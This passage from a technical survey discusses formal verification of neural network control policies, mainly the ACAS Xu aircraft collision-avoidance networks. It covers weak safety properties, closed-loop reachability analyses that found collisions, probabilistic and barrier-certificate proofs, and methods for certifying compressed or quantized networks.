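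Marzari and colleagues find a similar pattern for policy networks. Many tools perform about equally well on ACAS Xu, but on other control tasks, those based on bound propagation handle large numbers of cases better than exact solvers do. Their comparison covers only fully connected ReLU networks that choose from a short list of actions, on simple tasks such as balancing a pole or landing a simulated spacecraft.

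Verification is considered largely unsolved for two common kinds of policy, recurrent policies and transformers. A recurrent policy carries a memory from one step to the next, so verifying it requires determining which memories can arise. If the verifier allows too many, it reports violations that could never happen. Transformers, which underlie the vision-language-action models described earlier, use operations that do not split neatly into on and off. The competition includes two transformers for image classification, but they have fewer than 80,000 parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in the robot models.

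A single counterexample also shows little about how much of the input range is unsafe. Some tools try to map the whole unsafe region, which is harder still. For a vertical collision-avoidance network, computing an exact map took 6,352 seconds. The ε-ProVe method covered 90 per cent of the region in 0.65 seconds but wrongly included a small amount of safe space, so the accuracy of its map is expressed as a probability and is not proven.

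### How a correct proof can miss the danger

A property may be too weak to rule out dangerous behaviour. Property $\phi_3$ forbids only "clear of conflict", so a turn towards the intruder would satisfy it. A network that ignored its inputs and always advised a strong right turn could pass $\phi_1$ to $\phi_5$, given suitable fixed scores for the other advisories. It would fail the remaining five properties, but Katz and colleagues tested each of those on only one network, so it would have passed every property they checked for 40 of the 45 networks.

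Of the 36 real networks tested, 35 violated one of these properties, $\phi_2$, and the researchers later decided that this was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so they may continue a turn even when the intruder is far away, which $\phi_2$ did not allow for. When a verifier finds a violation, the engineer has to decide whether to change the network or the property, and should record the reason, since weakening a property until the network satisfies it proves very little.

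The input range can also leave out the situations that matter. At the speeds in $\phi_3$, two aircraft flying towards each other close at more than 1,900 feet per second, so from 1,800 feet they would meet in less than a second. The network will advise a turn, but at 3 degrees per second the aircraft can barely turn in that time. The property also covers only about one part in 40 million of the network's full input range by volume. To show that the network gives a useful warning, an engineer would have to verify it at longer distances and then show that the aircraft avoids the collision by following the advice, which requires a closed-loop proof.

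A change of units can also change the range of distances a property covers. Katz and colleagues wrote $\phi_9$ for distances of 2,000 to 7,000 feet. Jia and Rinard use the same numbers but describe their grid's distances in metres. If that label is right, they checked encounters more than three times as far apart as Katz and colleagues specified.

With camera images, an engineer usually cannot write the property formally. "If there is a pedestrian ahead, do not drive on" would require expressing "there is a pedestrian ahead" as limits on pixel values, which nobody can do. Most image benchmarks therefore test whether the network's answer stays the same when a particular picture is slightly altered. In the competition's transformer benchmark, each colour value may change by 1 part in 255. The MetaRoom benchmark, intended for indoor robots, covers camera movements of only around a hundredth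 of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. Such a proof applies only to images very close to those already collected, so it does not cover a pedestrian in a new place or in different light.

Some researchers replace the camera with a second network that generates images from a few numbers. One competition benchmark does this for a taxiing aircraft, using its distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that represent variation in the surroundings. The engineer can then write limits on four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. The proof holds only for images the generator can produce, so somebody still has to show that these include the images the real camera will capture.

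An engineer could also write a property in terms of the 29 numbers that Irfan and colleagues' driving policy receives from its perception software, but any proof would assume that those numbers are correct. If the software misses a pedestrian on an otherwise empty road, the policy receives the numbers for an empty road and can drive on without violating the property.

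## Proving that the network keeps the whole system safe

An open-loop property limits a single advisory, but a collision depends on the whole sequence of advisories and on how both aircraft move between them. A network can give a defensible advisory every second and still steer the aircraft into danger. To rule that out, an engineer has to verify the closed loop, which includes both the network and the motion of the aircraft.

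Let $\pi(s)$ be the advisory that the network issues in state $s$, and let $f$ be the motion model, which gives the state one second later:

$$s_{t+1}=f(s_t,\pi(s_t))$$

The system is safe if no run from a permitted starting state ever reaches an unsafe state. For ACAS Xu, the unsafe states are near mid-air collisions, and an encounter typically starts with the aircraft beyond the system's range of 60,760 feet.

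A system can also be safe even if its network fails an open-loop test. *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* studies an array of networks trained from a related lookup table for small drones. It checks whether each network gives a single advisory throughout regions where the table does. For one network, this held in only 67 per cent of the sampled volume. The paper nevertheless proves that, at one pair of speeds, a drone following the networks' advisories never collides. A wrong advisory does no harm if the drone never reaches the state that triggers it, or if later advisories correct the mistake.

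### Forward reachability

Forward reachability follows every permitted encounter at once. The engineer divides the possible states into small cells and marks those in which an encounter can begin. For each marked cell, an open-loop verifier lists every advisory the network can issue within that cell. The computer applies the motion model once for each advisory and marks all the cells the aircraft could occupy a second later. It repeats this until the set of marked cells stops changing or includes a collision.

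As in bound propagation, the system is safe if the set stops changing without including a collision, but the result is inconclusive if it includes one, because the marked cells also contain states that no aircraft can reach. This excess is called overapproximation.

The excess grows because the computer expands the region to whole cells after every step. Suppose the cells are 100 feet wide and the intruder's relative position shifts by 125 feet each second. Positions between 0 and 100 feet become positions between 125 and 225 feet, so the computer marks everything from 100 to 300 feet. A second later the marked region is 300 feet wide, and after a minute it is 6,100 feet wide, although the true region is still 100 feet wide. Cells of 10 feet would reduce the final width to 700 feet, but an encounter described by three variables would then need 1,000 times as many cells.

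Boundaries between advisories add to the excess. If the network's advisory is a left turn in some states of a cell and a right turn in others, the computer has to follow both turns from every state in the cell.

Irfan and colleagues fixed the drone's speed at 186 feet per second and the intruder's at 142, and assumed that the drone turns exactly as advised while the intruder flies straight. With 6.86 million cells, their analysis was inconclusive. With 34.6 million, it proved that the aircraft are at least 1,000 feet apart horizontally when they lose vertical separation. For the original lookup table, the same analysis guaranteed only 781 feet. The policy therefore kept its guarantee after compression in this case, but these figures are guaranteed minimums, not actual distances, so they do not establish that the networks are safer than the table.

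Another approach describes each set of states with linear constraints instead of a fixed grid. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues used this approach in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties* to show that ACAS Xu networks avoid a collision in ten chosen encounters in level flight. Each result covers one pair of speeds and a limited range of starting positions, at most 5,000 feet either way along one axis and 200 feet along the other. The analysis also updated the advisory every two seconds, whereas ACAS Xu updates it every second. In one encounter with uncertainty in both coordinates, one of the two tools kept splitting the sets until it ran out of memory.

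### Working backward from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, searched in the opposite direction and covered the full range of speeds and angles for which the networks were trained. They assumed conditions that favour the system: the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every advisory exactly and immediately, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. A real system would face much worse conditions, but it should at least be safe under these.

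Backward reachability starts from the unsafe states and works out which earlier states could have led to them. Only relative positions matter, so Bak and Tran placed the intruder at the origin, flying east, with the other aircraft within 500 feet of it. They divided these collisions by position (4 squares), own speed (11 ranges), intruder speed (12 ranges), heading (240 ranges), previous advisory (5) and whether the aircraft were changing altitude relative to each other (2):

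$$4\times11\times12\times240\times5\times2=1{,}267{,}200$$

For each of these partitions, the computer repeats three steps:

1. Move both aircraft back by one second, assuming that a particular advisory was in force.
2. Round the resulting states to a grid and run the network on every grid state among them.
3. Keep only the states in which the network would have issued that advisory.

If no states remain, no encounter can end in that partition. If the computer gets back to a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, it has found a complete path to a collision. At a fixed turn rate the motion is linear in the positions and velocities, so the computer can calculate each step back exactly. Bak and Tran therefore avoid the growing overestimate of forward reachability, but only for a system that rounds its state. Their rounding resembles Jia and Rinard's, except that it applies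 to positions, headings and speeds before the system converts them to network inputs.

The original networks have no rounding step, so a path found this way might not lead to a real collision. Bak and Tran ran the original networks from a starting state taken from the path. If the aircraft missed each other, the procedure halved the grid spacing and searched again. They prove that this procedure eventually produces either a safety proof for the rounded system or a collision in the original one.

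### Collisions in the unmodified network

With the coarsest grid, the search usually found a real collision in under a minute. Bak and Tran describe four encounters in detail, two of them found in later searches over restricted speeds.

| Encounter | Own speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder crossing from the left, level flight | 140 | 1,113 | The aircraft turned as soon as the intruder was in range, but could not get clear |
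| Tail chase, level flight | 114 | 1,100 | The aircraft turned back into the intruder's path |
| Fast own aircraft, altitude changing | 964 | 1,198 | The aircraft kept turning right during the last few seconds |
| Slow intruder, level flight | 111 | 390 | The advisory switched from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision |

The tail chase is the most worrying. The intruder approached from behind, and the slower aircraft was already clear of its path. Given their starting positions and speeds, the two would have passed about 4,250 feet apart if both had flown straight. When the intruder was about 54,500 feet away, the network advised a weak right turn. It kept advising right turns for the next 54 seconds, until the aircraft were 254 feet apart.

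None of the ten open-loop properties from the Reluplex study covers any moment of this encounter. The properties that allow an own aircraft this slow require either an intruder on a nearly opposite heading or a large vertical separation. The closed-loop results for chosen encounters did not reveal the problem either. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues analysed ten encounters, one of which was also a tail chase by a faster intruder, but the aircraft in front was flying at 463 feet per second instead of 114.

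Bak and Tran think the likely cause of the collision with the slow intruder is a jump in how the system represents the intruder's direction. As the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft, its direction changed from −180 to 180 degrees. These are the same direction, but the network receives them as opposite ends of its input range. The advisory changed sides at that moment.

The four encounters differ in seriousness. The one with changing altitude ended at 498.5 feet, only 1.5 feet inside the limit. The first might call for a longer detection range more than for a better network. Bak and Tran do not run the lookup table on the same encounters, and it may fail in some of them too, so their results do not establish that compression caused the collisions.

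### Why simulation had looked favourable

In the original compression study, the network had a lower estimated collision probability than the table over 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran simulated the same number of encounters, but used their own favourable assumptions and drew starting states evenly from the whole operating range. They repeated this 100 times for level flight and 100 times for changing altitude.

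The level-flight batches averaged 17.07 collisions each, or about one in 88,000 encounters. Most involved a fast intruder and a slow own aircraft, with average speeds of 998 and 133 feet per second. In 150 million level-flight runs, no collision involved an intruder slower than 928 feet per second, although the backward search had found one at 390 feet per second.

With changing altitude, the average was only 0.07 collisions per batch. If the number of collisions in a batch follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare independent events, the chance of finding none is

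$$e^{-0.07}\approx0.93$$

About 93 per cent of such batches would therefore contain no collisions. An engineer who ran one of these batches could use the rule for failure-free tests to conclude that the collision rate is below about 2 per million. That would be correct, since the estimated rate is about 1 in 21 million, but the dangerous encounters would still exist.

The favourable average is compatible with the counterexamples because a network can reduce collisions overall while causing some new ones. The original study estimated how often collisions occur, weighting encounters by how likely they are in real traffic and including sensor noise and manoeuvring intruders. Bak and Tran looked for any encounter in which the network itself leads to a collision. Suppose 1,000 of a million encounters would end in a collision without an avoidance system. A system that prevents 900 of these and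 causes 20 new ones leaves 120, a large improvement on average, although the people in the 20 new collisions would have been safer without it.

An average also doesn't show what caused a collision. In the original simulations, a noisy sensor, an unexpected manoeuvre or a bad advisory might have caused one. If the sensors are perfect and the intruder flies straight, any collision must result from the system's design.

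### A proof for fast aircraft only

In many of the collisions, the own aircraft was flying slowly, so Bak and Tran tried to prove safety for a fast one. They limited its speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and halved the grid spacing for positions and speeds. The search checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and found no path to a collision. When they tried speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found a collision at 964.

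The proof covers only the system with rounding, so it does not show that the unmodified networks are safe, even at these speeds. The speed range also has little practical use, because at 30,000 feet it includes only supersonic flight. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues put the speed of sound at that altitude at 678 miles per hour, or about 994 feet per second.

Bak and Tran also compared their method with earlier work by Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) on a simpler horizontal collision-avoidance system. Its networks had half as many units per layer, and the proof assumed fixed speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second. The analysis took 227 processor hours, mostly to determine which advisories the networks could issue in 74 million partitions.

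At the same two speeds, Bak and Tran proved the larger ACAS Xu networks safe, with rounding, in 60.6 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors, or at most about two processor hours. The slower method, however, applies to networks without a rounding step and can allow for sensor error, inexact turns and a pilot's delay.

Proofs for the full operating range remain difficult. In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) proposed a series of test problems in which increasingly many starting conditions vary. They judged that existing tools could not solve the last problem, in which all the starting conditions vary, unless the system rounds its state. In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues still describe scale as the main obstacle to closed-loop verification. They also point to a lack of standard benchmarks, which makes it hard to say which recent proof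 is the largest.

### Proving a limit on the probability of collision

A yes-or-no safety result is too coarse when the aircraft's motion is partly random. If an intruder aircraft may accelerate up or down at any moment, some series of accelerations will usually produce a collision. Reachability analysis then classifies the system as unsafe, however improbable that series is.

Sydney Katz and colleagues therefore calculated an upper limit on the probability of collision. They used networks for vertical collision avoidance, which advise climbing or descending, and not the ACAS Xu networks. As in forward reachability, they divided the states into cells and used a verifier to list the possible advisories in each. They then calculated a limit $P(c)$ for every cell $c$:

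$$P(c)=\max_{a\in A_c}\ \sum_i p_i\max_{c'\in C_i(a)}P(c')$$

Here $A_c$ is the set of advisories the network can issue somewhere in the cell, $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$th random outcome, and $C_i(a)$ is the set of cells that this outcome can lead to under advisory $a$. Every cell that contains a collision has $P=1$. The formula uses the worst case for both the advisory and the next cell. For example, if the network can issue two advisories in a cell, with collision limits of 2 and 5 per cent, the cell's limit is 5 per cent.

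These assumptions can make the limit useless. In a simplified test with the intruder descending at 90 feet per second, the first division into cells showed only that the collision probability was at most 1, which is true of any probability. Splitting the cells where the worst-case assumption made the most difference lowered the limit to 0.372 with 2.3 million cells and to 0.0268 with 12 million.

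The calculation for the full problem took about ten days on nine processor cores. It proved that the probability of a near mid-air collision is below 0.0605 for any encounter that starts 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. When both aircraft start in level flight, the limit is 0.0473. In the worst starting condition, both aircraft are descending fast and the intruder is about 660 feet below.

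The 6 per cent limit is not directly comparable with the original ACAS Xu estimate of about 1 in 8,000, because the limit applies to the worst starting state, while the estimate is an average over many encounters. The limit also includes a one-second delay in responding to advisories and a 20 per cent chance, each second, that the aircraft accelerates the wrong way. Ordinary simulation from the same starting points gave results close to the limit, so finer cells probably could not reduce it much. An assessor can learn from such a proof how often the system may fail in the hardest encounters, but the overall risk also depends on how common those encounters are.

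Some policies choose their actions at random, which adds another source of uncertainty. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calculate a range for the probability of each action across a group of similar states. If a robot brakes with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, their method uses whichever value in that range makes failure most likely. This gives an upper limit on the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps. If the ranges are too wide for the limit to be useful, the method splits the group of states into smaller ones.

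### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

Reachability analysis follows a system for as long as the encounter lasts. A barrier certificate makes that unnecessary. It is a function $B$ of the state that meets three conditions:

- $B(s)\le0$ in every starting state.
- $B(s)>0$ in every unsafe state.
- If $B(s)\le0$ now, then $B(f(s,\pi(s)))\le0$ at the next step.

The system starts with $B$ at or below zero, and no step can take it above zero, so it never reaches an unsafe state.

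For a warehouse robot that drives towards a shelf and can brake at 2 metres per second squared, a suitable function is

$$B=\frac{v^2}{4}-d$$

where $v$ is its speed in metres per second and $d$ is its distance from the shelf in metres. The first term is the distance the robot needs to stop, so $B$ is at or below zero whenever it has enough room. At 2 metres per second it needs 1 metre. To prove that the robot never hits the shelf, the engineer has to show that whenever it has room to stop, the network's next command still leaves enough room one step later.

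The last condition concerns only a single step, so a verifier can check it much as it would check an open-loop property, with the motion model added. Overapproximation error does not build up over a long run, and the proof covers runs of any length.

A Lyapunov function, the shrinking energy-like quantity used in robust control, can also prove safety if its value is below some threshold at every starting state and above that threshold at every unsafe state.

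The hard part is finding a suitable function. The robot's comes from a physics textbook, but an encounter between two aircraft has no such simple formula. Researchers therefore often train a second network as the certificate, then have to prove that it meets the conditions throughout the relevant range of states. Marzari and colleagues, who cite work on such proofs by Yang and colleagues (2024) and Hu and colleagues (2025), say that certificates "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden", because checking a learned certificate is itself a network verification problem. A policy may still be safe if the search for a certificate fails.

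### What a closed-loop proof leaves out

Irfan and colleagues tested how much error in the motion model their guarantee could tolerate. With errors of up to 0.1 degrees per second in both aircraft's turn rates, the guaranteed separation fell from 1,000 feet to 819. At 0.2 degrees per second it fell to 475, below the required 500 feet, so the proof failed. The aircraft might still be safe, since overapproximation could account for the shortfall, but 0.2 degrees per second is a small error compared with even a weak turn of 1.5 degrees per second.

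Real aircraft have to bank before they turn, and their speed can change during the turn. Sheikhi and Bak provide a more realistic test model, based on the F-16 fighter, that uses 16 variables for each aircraft.

A proof can also miss collisions that happen between time steps. Bak and Tran check for a collision only once per second, but at the speeds in their restricted proof, two aircraft can approach each other at up to 2,400 feet per second and cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone in less than half a second. They note that enlarging the sets of states would cover the time between checks, but they do not do this in their proof.

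Most of these proofs also assume perfect sensing. An engineer can allow for a bounded measurement error by including every advisory the network could issue for any possible measurement, but this makes the analysis less precise and does not cover an intruder that the sensors never detect.

The behaviour of other agents may be the hardest part to model. Sheikhi and Bak varied all the starting conditions in level flight and found 8 collisions in a million simulations when the intruder flew straight, but between 411 and 599 when it turned steadily in one direction, depending on the turn. No policy can guarantee safety against a faster intruder that deliberately steers towards the aircraft, so any proof has to assume some limit on what the intruder will do.

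The proofs also cover only one intruder, whereas ACAS Xu may have to handle up to 30. The number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of aircraft, and avoiding one intruder may put the aircraft in the path of another.

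## Getting a guarantee for the compressed network that runs on the device

A proof that the original policy has some property does not by itself show that the compressed policy has it, because compression changes the weights. The proof is still useful if the property held by a wide margin and compression changed the outputs very little. Otherwise the compressed network needs its own proof, which must describe the arithmetic the device actually performs.

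### When a property carries over

Let $f$ be the original network and $f'$ the compressed one. Suppose their outputs differ by at most $\delta$ for every input in the stated range, and the property requires an output of at most $c$. If the original never exceeds $c-m$, it has a margin of $m$. When $m\ge\delta$,

$$f'(x)\le f(x)+\delta\le c-m+\delta\le c$$

and the property carries over. An engineer can check the margin by running the verifier on the original again with the stricter limit $c-\delta$.

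The two-unit network used earlier to explain verification, with an output weight added, shows how the rule works:

$$y=0.95\,(\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)),\qquad -1\le x\le1$$

The largest output is 0.95, so the network satisfies $y\le0.97$ with a margin of 0.02. Rounding the weight to the nearest quarter changes it from 0.95 to 1. The outputs then differ by up to 0.05, which is more than the margin, and the property fails because the compressed network outputs 1 at $x=1$. Rounding to the nearest sixteenth gives a weight of 0.9375. This changes the output by at most 0.0125, which is less than the margin, so the compressed network also satisfies the property.

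The property can still hold when $\delta$ is larger than the margin. For example, rounding the weight down to 0.75 changes the output by up to 0.2, ten times the margin, but it only lowers the output, so the property still holds.

For a network that scores advisories, compression can move each score by up to $\delta$, so the gap between two scores can shrink by up to $2\delta$. Property $\phi_3$ of ACAS Xu forbids "clear of conflict" when an intruder is approaching from directly ahead. It therefore holds for the compressed network if, at every input in the range, some other advisory beats "clear of conflict" by more than $2\delta$ in the original network. This rule cannot show that both networks always choose the same advisory, because two advisories have equal scores at the boundary between them, and even a tiny $\delta$ can move that boundary.

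The rule also extends to the closed loop. If the policy outputs a continuous command, an engineer can prove that the system stays safe with any error of up to $\delta$ in the original network's command. That proof covers every compressed policy within $\delta$ of the original. If the policy instead chooses from a short list of advisories, a reachability analysis can follow every advisory that scores within $2\delta$ of the original's best, because the compressed network cannot choose any other. Both methods make the analysis more conservative, so it is more likely to be inconclusive.

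### Verifying from scratch or bounding the difference

Engineers have several ways to get a guarantee for the compressed network, and the guarantees differ in kind.

| Approach | What it guarantees | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the compressed network from scratch | The property itself, for every input in the range | Repeats the whole proof |
| Bound the difference from the original | Outputs within $\delta$ for every input in the range | Needs a margin, and networks with matching units |
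| Reuse the old proof | The property itself, for every input in the range | Saves little if compression changed the network's behaviour |
| Certify similarity with a probability | Outputs within a tolerance for a stated share of inputs | Allows any behaviour on the remaining inputs |
| Train for compression, then verify | Whatever the final verification proves | Requires retraining |

Verifying the compressed network from scratch needs no margin, and it works even for a distilled network whose layers don't correspond to the original's. The best verifiers settle each of the standard ACAS Xu properties within two minutes, so verifying from scratch is the natural first choice for a policy of that size. Bounding the difference between the two networks is more attractive when many properties must be transferred, because the same $\delta$ works for all of them over the same input range.

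Finding $\delta$ by calculating each network's output range and subtracting one from the other gives very loose bounds, because it ignores the fact that both networks receive the same input. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) illustrates this with $f(x)=2.1x$ and $f'(x)=2x$ for $x$ between −1 and 1. Subtracting the ranges gives a difference anywhere between −4.1 and 4.1, although the true difference is $0.1x$, which never exceeds 0.1 in magnitude.

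ReluDiff instead pairs each unit of one network with its counterpart in the other and calculates a range for the difference between them, layer by layer. If $h_{k-1}$ is the original's output from the previous layer and $d_{k-1}$ is the difference between the two networks there, the difference in the next layer's sums is

$$e_k=(W_k-W'_k)\,h_{k-1}+W'_k\,d_{k-1}+(b_k-b'_k)$$

where $W$ stands for the weights and $b$ for the biases. The first term is the new error from changing this layer's weights, and the second is the error inherited from earlier layers. Applying ReLU to both sums cannot enlarge the difference between them or reverse its sign.

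In the two-unit example, rounding changes only the output weight, by 0.05. Each hidden unit outputs between 0 and 1, so the first calculation gives a difference of at most 0.1. Splitting the inputs at $x=0$ switches one unit off in each half and gives the exact maximum of 0.05. Subtracting the two output ranges would give a bound of 2.

When the bound is too loose, ReluDiff splits the range of one input and recomputes the bound on each part. It selects the input that could contribute most to the difference between the networks, based on the width of the input's range and how differently the two networks respond to it.

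Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on 49 networks whose weights they had shortened from 32-bit to 16-bit floating-point numbers. With a limit of 30 minutes per case, it proved the required bound in 745 of 842 cases, while two single-network verifiers each proved at most 413. On the ACAS Xu networks, it proved a bound of 0.05 in 123 of 142 cases, while the other tools did so in 69 and 8. It took less than 50 seconds in total for the 42 networks in one group, while the faster of the other two tools took more than six hours. It did worst on a digit classifier with 4,096 hidden units, proving the bound in 22 of 100 cases when every pixel could vary slightly.

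The ACAS Xu result gives only limited reassurance. A difference of 0.05 in each score could reverse a gap of up to 0.1 between two advisories, which is a tenth of the scores' range of −0.5 to 0.5. In many states, the gap between the best two advisories is much smaller than that. Paulsen and colleagues bounded only one output in each case, but an engineer would need a bound for every score that the property compares. The compression was also mild, since shortening weights to 16 bits changes most of them by less than 0.1 per cent.

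*NeuroDiff* (2020) improves on ReluDiff by using tighter linear approximations when it cannot determine whether a unit is on or off. *QEBVerif* (2022) describes a method for checking error bounds on quantized networks. The method never accepts a false bound and can in principle decide whether any given bound holds. The paper also reports that networks with larger quantization errors may be less robust.

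Pairing units works for quantization and for pruning individual weights, because both leave the layers the same shape. If pruning has removed whole units, an engineer can add them back in the analysis with their outputs fixed at zero. Pairing is of little use for a distilled network, which usually has no matching units.

### Reusing the old proof

A proof by splitting divides the problem into many cases, each with some units fixed on and others fixed off, and rules out a violation in every case. *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) records why each case was ruled out and checks whether those reasons still apply after compression.

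Suppose the verifier ruled out the case in which unit 3 is on, unit 7 is off and unit 12 is on. If the state of unit 7 made no difference to that conclusion, Li and Li's method drops the condition on unit 7. It keeps dropping conditions until removing any more would make a violation possible. The remaining conditions form a minimal unsatisfiable core, which can rule out many cases at once.

The method first checks each core with the compressed network's weights. If every core still rules out a violation, the property holds. If a core fails, the method searches only the cases that core had covered. When the original network violated the property, the search starts near the old counterexample.

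A core can fail, as in the two-unit network, where the original proof for positive $x$ relies on $0.95x$ never exceeding 0.97. Rounding the weight to 1.0 makes a violation possible, and the search can find one at $x=0.98$. Because the search uses the old proof only as a guide, the final result is as strong as a proof from scratch.

Li and Li quantized the 45 ACAS Xu networks and checked the first two standard properties. Every core survived in 17.4 per cent of the proofs, and at least 95 per cent of the cores survived in another 76.8 per cent. Reuse made verification about 14.1 times as fast on average. They also pruned 20 per cent of the connections from eight small digit classifiers, and the average speed-up was 9.2 times. Pruning disrupted the proofs more than quantization did. At most a fifth of the cores survived in 16.7 per cent of the pruning results, and in three cases reuse was much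 slower than verifying from scratch.

Li and Li measured these speed-ups against a simple solver they built themselves and left out cases in which both methods ran out of time. They acknowledge that overall performance may be unsatisfactory and suggest combining proof reuse with a stronger verifier. The ACAS Xu results therefore do not show that reusing a proof is faster than running one of today's best tools from scratch.

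### Similarity for most inputs

A compressed network fails a strict similarity test if its output differs too much from the original network's on even one input. In *SimCert*, Li, Song and Li (2026) consider this too strict for many uses. Their method certifies that the two networks' outputs differ by at most $\epsilon$ on at least a share $\gamma$ of the inputs in a region.

The method first calculates two linear functions of the input that bound the difference between the networks from below and above. It then treats the input as random and limits the probability that these functions go outside the tolerance. For this it uses Bernstein's inequality, which, for a random quantity $D$ with mean $\mu$, variance $v$ and largest deviation $r$ from the mean, and for any positive number $s$, is

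$$\Pr(D\ge\mu+s)\le e^{-3s^2/(6v+2rs)}$$

An older method, PROVEN, uses Hoeffding's inequality, which accounts for the range of $D$ but not its variance. Bernstein's inequality accounts for both, and it tends to give a tighter bound because compression errors usually vary little.

The bounds from Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities can still be very loose. In Li and colleagues' example, one input is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the difference lies between $0.09x-0.45$ and $0.03x+0.40$, and the tolerance is 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees similarity with a probability of at least 0.139, and Bernstein's raises this to 0.236. But the difference never exceeds 0.43, and it stays above −0.5 whenever $x$ is above about −0.56, so the probability is actually at least about 0.78. The inequalities are more useful when there are many inputs, because this direct calculation is then harder.

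On the ACAS Xu networks, the new method gave narrower probability ranges than the older one. Li and colleagues also pruned an image classifier with five layers of 2,048 units, then looked for the largest change to 30 pixels under which the original and pruned versions stayed similar. With 5 per cent of the network pruned, they could certify a change of 0.310, on a scale from 0 to 1, if the two versions had to stay similar on all inputs. This rose by 20 per cent, to 0.372, if they had to stay similar on only 99.99 per cent of inputs.

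Li and colleagues mention 99.99 per cent as a possible level for aviation. If an aircraft's states during a one-minute encounter followed the assumed distribution, the chance of entering at least one uncertified state could be as high as $60\times10^{-4}$, or 0.6 per cent, which is about 39 times the collision probability estimated for the original ACAS Xu table. Most of these states would probably be harmless, but the certificate does not limit what the compressed network does in them.

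Another weakness is that the method draws each input variable independently from its own range, whereas the distance, speed and heading of real aircraft are related. Pick-to-Learn, described earlier, at least uses recorded situations, and it can include compression in training.

### Training a network to stay provable after compression

An engineer can also prepare for compression during training. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (Xu and Singh, 2025) presents CACTUS, a method that computes the training loss on both the full network and compressed versions of it. One part of the loss rewards correct answers, and another rewards outputs that a verifier should be able to bound easily.

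For pruning, CACTUS removes weights from the current network at each training step and trains the full and pruned networks together. Quantization rounds the weights, which gives the training algorithm no useful gradient, so CACTUS instead looks for the small weight changes that do the most damage. Rounding to a grid with spacing $q$ moves each weight by at most $q/2$, so if training covers every change up to that size, it also covers the rounded network. CACTUS only approximates the worst change, so the engineer still has to verify the compressed network.

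Xu and Singh tested image classifiers, not control policies. They measured certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the network's answer is correct and α,β-CROWN can prove that no small change to the pixels alters it. The figures below are for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, with each colour value allowed to change by up to 2/255 of its range. SABR is a leading training method that does not account for compression, and QA-IBP is a training method designed for 8-bit networks.

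| Version | SABR | QA-IBP | CACTUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 62.83% | 58.26% | 60.73% |
| 16-bit floating point | 31.25% | n/a | 58.27% |
| 8-bit integers | 17.86% | 56.90% | 58.33% |

CACTUS loses about two percentage points before compression but keeps nearly all of its certified accuracy afterwards. SABR's collapse at 16 bits is puzzling because the conversion should hardly change most weights, so comparing CACTUS with SABR may exaggerate its benefit. The comparison with QA-IBP is more informative, and it shows a small advantage for CACTUS at 8 bits.

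Training also has to match the planned compression. On a harder version of the test, a network trained for pruning had a certified accuracy of 21.64 per cent after quantization to 8 bits, while one trained for quantization had 28.81 per cent. Allowing for compression increased training time from 296 minutes to 365 for quantization and 416 for pruning.

### Verifying the integers that the device computes

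Many verifiers treat a network as a formula over real numbers. An 8-bit network computes with integers and rounds after every layer, so a proof about its rounded weights in exact arithmetic can still be wrong. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, write the calculation for each unit as

$$\bar x_i=\min\left\{\max\left\{\bar b_i+\mathrm{int}\left(2^{-F}\sum_j\bar w_{ij}\bar x_j\right),0\right\},2^F N\right\}$$

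The bars mark stored integers, $F$ is the number of bits after the binary point, and $N$ is the largest value a unit may output. The function int drops the fractional part. A bit-exact proof includes this step for every unit.

Dropping these remainders has a surprising consequence. Part of an example by Giacobbe and colleagues halves the input, subtracts the result from 1 and multiplies by 1.5. One bit after the binary point is enough to store all the weights exactly, so any error comes from the intermediate results. For an input of 1.5, the network computes:

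| Bits after the binary point | Half the input | 1 minus that | Times 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the property requires an output of at least 0.3, the network satisfies it with three bits, violates it with two and satisfies it again with one. The two errors in the one-bit version happen to raise the output back above 0.3. Verifying the 16-bit and 4-bit versions of a policy therefore does not show that the 8-bit version is safe.

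Giacobbe and colleagues tested a digit classifier with 890 units at precisions from 6 to 10 bits. Conclusions drawn from the real-valued network were generally wrong more often for the quantized one as the number of bits fell, and the classifier needed more bits to be robust than one would expect from its ordinary accuracy.

The proof method represents every integer as a string of bits and passes the resulting formula to a general-purpose solver. Arranging each long sum as a balanced tree instead of a chain made the formula much easier to solve. Even so, the solver took a median of 3 hours and 41 minutes, and up to 16 hours, to find an attack on a single image.

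Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) explain part of the difficulty in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*. A ReLU unit in real arithmetic has two straight pieces, but rounding turns its output into a staircase with many flat steps, so the linear methods behind most verifiers lose their advantage. They made bit-exact verification up to three orders of magnitude faster by fixing values that can be determined in advance, using as few bits as possible and removing duplicated calculations.

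They also prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, which contains verification in real arithmetic, and most computer scientists believe it also includes harder problems.

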